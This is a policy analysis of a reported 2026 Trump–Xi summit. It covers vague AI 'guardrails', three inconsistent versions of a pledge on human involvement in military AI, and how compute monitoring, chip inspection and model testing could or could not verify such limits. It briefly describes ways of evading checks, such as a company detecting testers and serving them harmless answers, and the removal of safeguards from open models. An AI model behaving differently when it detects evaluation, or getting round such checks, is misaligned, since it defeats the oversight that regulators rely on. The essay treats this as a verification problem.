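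The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes one sentence from Xi on AI. He said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's security risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to the same readout, Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

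Xi had already spoken of human control at the White House in September. The two governments had said the purpose of their dialogue was to exchange views. Coordination would go further, but Xi did not say what they should coordinate. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but the readout does not record him asking Trump for either.

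The White House's fact sheet on the whole Asian trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), opens with Trump's "America First agenda" and the billions he had secured. The American statements on AI that made the news came from interviews with Trump and Bessent.

### "Minimum guardrails"

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave NBC on the day of the meeting. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had talked about super intelligence and agreed that both had a strong interest in it. He added, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," and said they "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum.

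BigGo converts its dollar figures into yen, so it probably worked from a Japanese report. If so, Trump's words were translated from English into Japanese and back, and his original wording may have been slightly different.

According to the headline, the two leaders agreed on guardrails, but in the quotations Trump describes only a shared interest and a shared opinion. He did not explain what the guardrails were, and he had not explained the ones he called "standard" in May.

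Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to a Reuters report summarised in News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). He may have said this before he met Xi. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), dated 19 November, describes a live interview "last night", and the evening of 18 November in Washington was the morning of the 19th in Shenzhen. If he spoke before the meeting, he was describing what he expected of Xi rather than what they had just agreed.

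Another of his answers may matter more for limits on AI models. Asked about working on AI regulation with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, Trump said he would not veto reasonable safeguards, but he objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. A law he is willing to sign could give Washington the authority over American companies that it would need before promising Beijing anything about their models.

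### Three versions of the military pledge

Bessent was more specific than either president. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

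The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried put the broadest version in its headline and first sentence. It also mentioned "other safeguards" in the agreement but didn't name any.

Suppose an AI-guided drone patrolling a front line identifies a truck as an ammunition carrier and destroys it without human approval. Under Bessent's first version, this breaks the agreement because the AI made a military decision with no human involved. Under the other two, it is allowed unless destroying one truck counts as "major", and hardly any officer in a large war would say that it does. An army could therefore carry out thousands of such strikes without any of them counting as major.

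A small strike can also have very large consequences. With the same amount of explosive it used on the truck, the drone could start a war by sinking a patrol boat near Taiwan in peacetime. So the two governments could not define "major" by the size of the weapon or the number of targets alone. If they defined it by the consequences, a human would have to judge those before the strike for the pledge to mean much.

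The word "launched" in the third version matters nearly as much. If a general orders an offensive and drones then choose their own targets for three weeks, the third version is satisfied because the general was involved in launching the offensive. The second version seems to forbid this, because the AI is acting autonomously within a major action.

| Invented case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | AI not autonomous in "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
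|---|---|---|---|
| A drone destroys one truck without approval | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A warship's AI shoots down an incoming missile before the crew can react | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A general orders an offensive, and drones choose the targets | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An AI system starts a bombing campaign that nobody ordered | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

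Even the first column depends on what "involved" means. A government could argue that the officer who launched the drone or switched on the ship's defences was involved in everything the system did afterwards. The broadest version would then cover little more than the narrowest.

The narrowest version is probably closest to what both armed forces would accept. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react, and no navy is likely to give up these guns. Both governments would also give up very little by promising that a human will start every major operation, since neither is known to want a machine that can start a war.

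### Is there a text, and does China confirm it?

Xinhua's readout contains no military pledge. EconoTimes noted that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, and News Made Clear found no specific new AI rules in the version from China's embassy in Washington. These three Chinese accounts are probably the same official text, so their omissions count as one piece of evidence.

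China's silence does not rule out an agreement. After the Lima meeting in 2024, China's main readout left out a commitment on military AI that another official Chinese account included. Beijing may have agreed to something in Shenzhen and preferred not to publish it. Or Bessent may have taken Xi's statement that AI must stay under human control and applied it to the armed forces himself.

So far, the military pledge looks more like the protocol Bessent announced in May, for which he was also the only source, than like his alert channel, which both governments confirmed within about a week. However, he said the presidents had already made the pledge, while in May he was talking about the future.

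The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is a stronger commitment in form than the Shenzhen pledge. Both governments published the same sentence, and it covers one act that is fairly easy to recognise, the decision to use a nuclear weapon. The Shenzhen pledge covers far more, including ordinary bombs and drones, but it exists only as three remarks by a Treasury secretary. If one side accused the other of breaking it, they would first have to argue about what they had pledged.

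Even so, the pledge may bear on the older promise that Biden made and Trump inherited. A nuclear launch is a major military operation by any definition, so if Bessent is right, Trump has now accepted the substance of that promise.

The presidents published a written agreement that day, a declaration issued jointly with Russia after a separate meeting with its president, Vladimir Putin. The full text is in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. In the last, the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

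The three presidents' declaration on nuclear war does not mention AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had suggested asking Russia to adopt the Lima principle, and the declaration would have been an obvious place to do that. Perhaps Putin objected or nobody raised the idea. The new nuclear dialogue could still take it up.

The next day Trump called the declaration "first-of-its-kind" and said the three countries had "formally agreed" that nuclear conflict must never happen, according to Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026). Nobody has described the AI pledge as formal. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

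### Chips, regulation and autonomous weapons

On Monday 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that Chinese buyers could get under licence. The chip had come up when the presidents spoke in May, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

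Bessent told CNBC that the Chinese had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. He played down differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, and said that everyone in the administration followed Trump's instructions. Bessent talks to China about shared AI risks, but Lutnick's department decides which chips China may buy. Beijing has complained since before the summit that the US seeks cooperation on AI while restricting chip sales.

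He also argued that competition would not affect the military pledge. He is probably right, since an army with fewer chips can still have a human give the orders. The argument is weaker for limits on commercial models, because a Chinese company already short of computing power would have to use some of it for tests and safeguards at the request of the country restricting its supply.

Trump addressed the Asia-Pacific leaders before he met Xi. According to EconoTimes, he said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle it. BigGo Finance reported that he opposed "strong regulations" and added, "Frankly, I won't allow that." The difference between the two accounts matters because a limit that only two governments agree on is not global, but it could still be strong if it changed what companies build.

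Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade, and the United States and Russia have long resisted binding rules. If the United States believed that humans must take part in any military decision an AI makes, it could propose that rule in Geneva. Its preference for voluntary rules fits the narrow version of the pledge better, although American diplomats adopted that preference well before the Shenzhen meeting.

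The Pentagon has also wanted large numbers of autonomous weapons for years. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within two years, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. The narrow form of the pledge allows such drones, because officers would still launch the operations. The broad form would require a person to take part in every strike, which could rule out using the drones where the enemy jams radio signals.

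### Was this what Bessent had predicted?

In one sense, Bessent's October forecast quickly came true. He had said the two countries could agree on what AI models should not do, and in November he said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He phrased both statements in terms of what AI should not do, and he may have had the military limit in mind when he spoke to Axios.

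The pledge prohibits one military use of AI but places no requirements on the companies that build the models, so it does not address uncontrolled agents or non-state actors, the dangers Bessent had discussed with Axios.

In November, his answer on cyberattacks was that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. His answer did not involve an agreement. A month and a half earlier, he had cited the same sort of models as a reason for China to cooperate.

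The November pledge ruled out using AI in launching major military operations. The Russian headlines of 3 October described this better than Bessent's own words did, because they said the two countries might agree on areas where AI may not be used. The match was luck, since the Bessent remark they were reporting was about models.

### The next meeting, in Miami

Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and trade seemed likely to take up most of the meeting. In Shenzhen they had not finished a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne reported that they would probably deal with both matters in Miami. Bessent said he was approaching that meeting with "a very realistic point of view". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who thought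 that the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could all strain relations.

George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might start with something easy to build trust. By that reasoning, AI would come later. But according to the Shenzhen readout, the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and the military pledge would need only one sentence in it. If they published that sentence in matching words, as they did after Lima, readers would know whether China had agreed and whether the pledge included the word "major".

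## Could a prohibition be checked and enforced?

Even if the two governments published the Shenzhen military pledge in matching words, each would need a way to check whether the other was keeping it. They have not announced a way to check that pledge or any other limit on AI. With existing methods, they could partly check a rule about which models companies may release, but they could hardly check one about what an army or an intelligence service does with a model it already has.

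### Why missiles were easier to check

During the Cold War, satellites let each side watch the other build missile silos and submarines. But AI work happens indoors, and most of it is civilian, as the Stanford security researcher Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Inspectors inside the building would not see much more, because a computer looks the same whatever it is doing. They would have to read the code it was running, and Lin thinks a determined adversary could fairly easily disguise what that code is for. He concludes that any agreement limiting military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

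*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. No such measurement exists for an AI model, because the same weights can help with either a vaccine or a dangerous virus.

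Biological weapons are a closer comparison. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the convention that bans such weapons still has no permanent inspection system. Daley places large AI data centres between fermenters and missile silos. They need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide, but one data centre may serve shoppers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

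Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, while answering one terrorist's question takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. Most research on verification deals with computing on the scale of training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), probably the most detailed survey of the methods, covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

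Sceptics of AI arms control say that there is nothing to count. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, observes that AI has no equivalent of the battleship tonnage that countries limited in the 1920s. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), some researchers answer that governments can count chips. Counting chips is a good way to check a limit on building models, but it doesn't show what people ask the models to do.

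### The available means

A government could test its own companies' models and show the other side the results. The other side would have to trust that each company had submitted the same model it sells. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the tests in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets. The chip could also confirm that the tested weights match those in the product. Nvidia already sells chips with such a feature, but a well-resourced state might be able to break into them. Bessent has reportedly been reluctant to share such information at all.

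Each side could instead test the other's public products without asking. Baker and colleagues warn that this would miss every model that is not public. A dishonest company might also recognise the testers from their questions or internet addresses and give them only harmless answers.

Inspecting data centres requires no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moved them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as possible now, but says that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also miss whatever a country doesn't declare. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes inspections by live video, notes that nuclear inspectors in the 1980s relied on visits to facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

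Inspectors would need records to find out what the chips are doing. The chips could log their own activity, devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips, or sensors could measure how much electricity the chips use. Inspectors would compare these records with what the operator had declared. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trusted, to see whether it gave the same result. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably get around all of these methods until researchers make substantial progress.

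*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests one of these methods by recording the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while training models, answering requests and doing unrelated work. Some of the training took place during periods declared as answering requests, to imitate a company secretly building a model. But the current is unlikely to distinguish a question about vaccines from one about making a pathogen, since both are requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data going in and out of a group of chips, but leaves others to decide whether the work was allowed.

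Daley points out that records could also expose secrets, such as how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which buildings it uses for national security work. A government that fears this will hand over less. The other side will then be less sure that the government is complying, and the other side's domestic critics will demand more access. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

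Governments can also spy on each other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. Using mostly public sources, Epoch AI located 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and identified the companies that own 15.7 million of them. It looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

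Insiders may be more useful than satellites for detecting breaches. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. A secret use of an existing model might involve five officers, compared with hundreds of engineers for a secret project to train a large one.

Finally, companies can report what their customers do. Many already run filters that look for prohibited uses, and Anthropic discovered espionage and Moonshot's fake accounts by monitoring its own service. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), adding another prohibited subject to such filters would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the filters cover everything would be very hard. A company may also hesitate to report its own government.

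| Means | What exists now | What is still a proposal or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test results | Voluntary government tests of some American models | Proof for a rival government that the tested model is the real one |
| Inspection of data centres | Counting chips, cameras | An agreement that lets foreign inspectors in |
| Records kept on or near chips | Some basic security features | Records that a hostile state cannot fake |
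| Intelligence gathering | Satellites, spies, public records | Reliable detection of small sites |
| Reports from companies | Filters and published reports on misuse | Proof that nothing is missing |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only about half of the prohibitions on AI uses in the places it studied specify any way of detecting a breach. A government can still investigate its own citizens later, but it can't send police to investigate another country's missile command.

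### A human in nuclear launch decisions

The clearest breach of this rule would be a computer that can order a launch by itself. Probably only the people who built or operated it would know, unless one of them talked or a foreign spy found out. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, calls how each country is integrating AI into its military "a well-kept secret".

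A less obvious breach would be to leave a president formally in charge but with only an AI system's warning to go on. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin thinks that an AI system relying on the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. The other side could not tell by satellite whether a president had weighed the evidence or simply followed the AI system's warning.

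The two governments could at least question each other about their declared policies. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" makes this promise broader than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 says humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons under their control. Each side could ask which steps the other's officers have to carry out in person. The answers might be false, but intelligence agencies could compare them with what they find.

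### No model that helps make pathogens

A company could break this rule by releasing a model that guides a novice through making a dangerous virus, or by quietly turning off its filters for some customers. Outsiders could detect the first kind of breach by testing the model. Baker and colleagues give the example of a similar rule that requires developers to test advanced models for the help they give with weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing them widely.

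Checking compliance would be easier for the US than for China. American testers can download Chinese open-weight models and examine them for as long as they like. Chinese testers would need access to closed American models, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. MacCarthy and Schonander quote an analyst who calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". Without some arrangement for testing, China would have to rely on American assurances.

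The test is delicate because the testers need to know what a dangerous answer looks like. A low score would not prove that the model was safe, since a terrorist might ask better questions than the testers did. If somebody made a virus with a model's help, investigators could not tell from the virus which model had been used. They would need the person's computer or the company's records.

Outsiders would not notice a state laboratory using a private, unfiltered copy of a model. The prohibition that looks easiest to agree on covers only help for non-state actors, so the laboratory's use would not breach it unless the copy leaked.

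### No AI attacks on power grids

Here everybody would notice the damage, but proving that AI had caused it would be difficult. Engineers might find the hostile code in a control system after a blackout, but human hackers write such code too, and the attackers may have routed the attack through computers in several other countries.

If the attackers used a closed model, the company that runs it would be the best source of evidence, since it might have records of their requests. But a government would more likely use a model on its own servers. Baker and colleagues doubt that power sensors could detect such small-scale use, because the power it draws could be smaller than the sensors' margin of error.

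Hackers might also enter a grid's control system and wait there for years. If the operators found them, the other government could say that no attack had taken place. The rule would have to cover preparations too, though both armed forces would dislike that. It would also work better if it banned all attacks on power grids, with or without AI, because the victim would then have to prove who did it but not that they used AI.

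### What could one side do about a breach?

The usual threat behind an arms agreement is that if one side stops complying, the other will too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the same threat for AI agreements that provide verification but no automatic enforcement. The threat makes little sense for the rule on pathogens. The US would not punish China for a dangerous Chinese model by letting American companies help terrorists, who might well attack Americans. Nor would it put a computer in control of its own missiles because China had done so.

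Penalties for breaking these two rules would have to be something other than retaliation in kind. Daley suggests closer inspections or a loss of market access. Attacks on power grids are an exception because each side could credibly threaten to retaliate in kind, but carrying out that threat would cause a second blackout and perhaps a war.

### Models that people have already downloaded

The US and Chinese governments can bind themselves and their own companies, but not developers in other countries or everyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model.

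Rules about release could still affect the next model. Before publication, the developer normally has the only copies, so its government can require tests and block the release if the results are bad. The tests would have to include versions with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. After publication, compliance is unusually easy to check, because the other government can download the model and repeat the tests without inspecting data centres. But if it finds a breach, people will already have copies of the dangerous model. It would therefore want to see the test results before the release, when it would again have to decide whether to trust them.

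Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Users would then have to teach the model what it had never learned, which is harder than removing a refusal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that companies already filter some illegal material out of their training data, but that outsiders typically don't verify this.

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes enforcing rules through the websites and cloud companies that distribute models. Independent auditors would test models for risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and American hosts would have to confirm that foreign open models had passed before offering them. American models would face the same tests. People could still share copies privately, but most businesses would probably not bother. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep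 limits on open models out of the US–China talks, but each country could adopt a rule like this at home.

The US is some way from requiring its most capable models to be closed. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the government's voluntary review covers closed models and that, under its text, nothing in it restricts open models after their release. China may act first, as MacCarthy reports that Beijing is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, which would remove much of the future enforcement problem without any agreement.

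Even a few months' delay would help against hackers. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could repair their software, and that by July the programme included 150 organisations in 15 countries. The longer an equally capable open model takes to appear, the more they can repair. Delay would help less against pathogens, because developing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing a program.

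### Trust first, or promises first?

Since so little can be checked, commentators disagree about what the two governments should do first. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both sides to meet regularly and explain, without bargaining, how they test models and reduce risks. Red lines might follow "eventually", once these meetings had built some trust. Their best argument is that a negotiation would make safety a concession that China offers in return for chips. Specialists who only compare methods have less reason to hold back, and before presidents announce a limit, they would learn whether anyone can define and test it.

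This could take too long. Daley describes an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, and their methods later became part of a treaty. He considers their work a useful model but says the work on AI can't take that long. Trust may also never develop, however often the specialists meet.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, doesn't think trust is necessary. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer because it would itself suffer from an accident. Neither country would have to check on the other, because they wouldn't have promised each other anything. Talks would still help the two sides learn from each other. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan argues, the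 United States should want even its adversaries to use it. Officials can often tell from a conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

MacCarthy and Schonander approve of Sheehan's approach and differ from him mainly in emphasis. They treat red lines as a possible later stage, while he treats binding agreements as a bonus. The weakness of relying on self-interest is that, as Baker and colleagues point out, a country that is careful alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same danger from the other country's models. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough.

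Others would state some prohibitions now, whether or not anyone can verify them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a formal commitment by the main nuclear powers to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Chris McGuire, another former official, gives the best reason in the ChinaTalk interview. He says that leaving the first launch decision to the president has little downside beyond a few very stressful minutes, while removing humans would add a lot of risk for very little benefit. Each side therefore gains by keeping the promise even if the other is lying.

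R Street responds by citing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while the countries that complied went without such weapons. R Street concludes from this that the United States should talk to China about AI but accept no enforceable limits.

The example is a strong warning about rules that a government can gain by breaking, because the Soviet leaders wanted the weapons they had renounced. Neither Xi nor Trump has any obvious reason to want a computer to start a nuclear war or a terrorist to get help with a virus, so unverified promises on those two subjects would be fairly safe. They would also change little by themselves. A promise about pathogens would matter only if each government then made its companies keep it, which would depend more on its authority over those companies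 than on inspections in the other country. But both armed forces might want a secret ability to black out the other country's cities, so R Street's warning does apply to a promise not to develop one.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required inspections. Daley recounts that Moscow offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, but that year they signed a treaty that left out underground tests. Washington and Beijing could likewise start with the nuclear promise and pre-release tests of models, and leave out secret attacks on power grids until there is a way to trace them.
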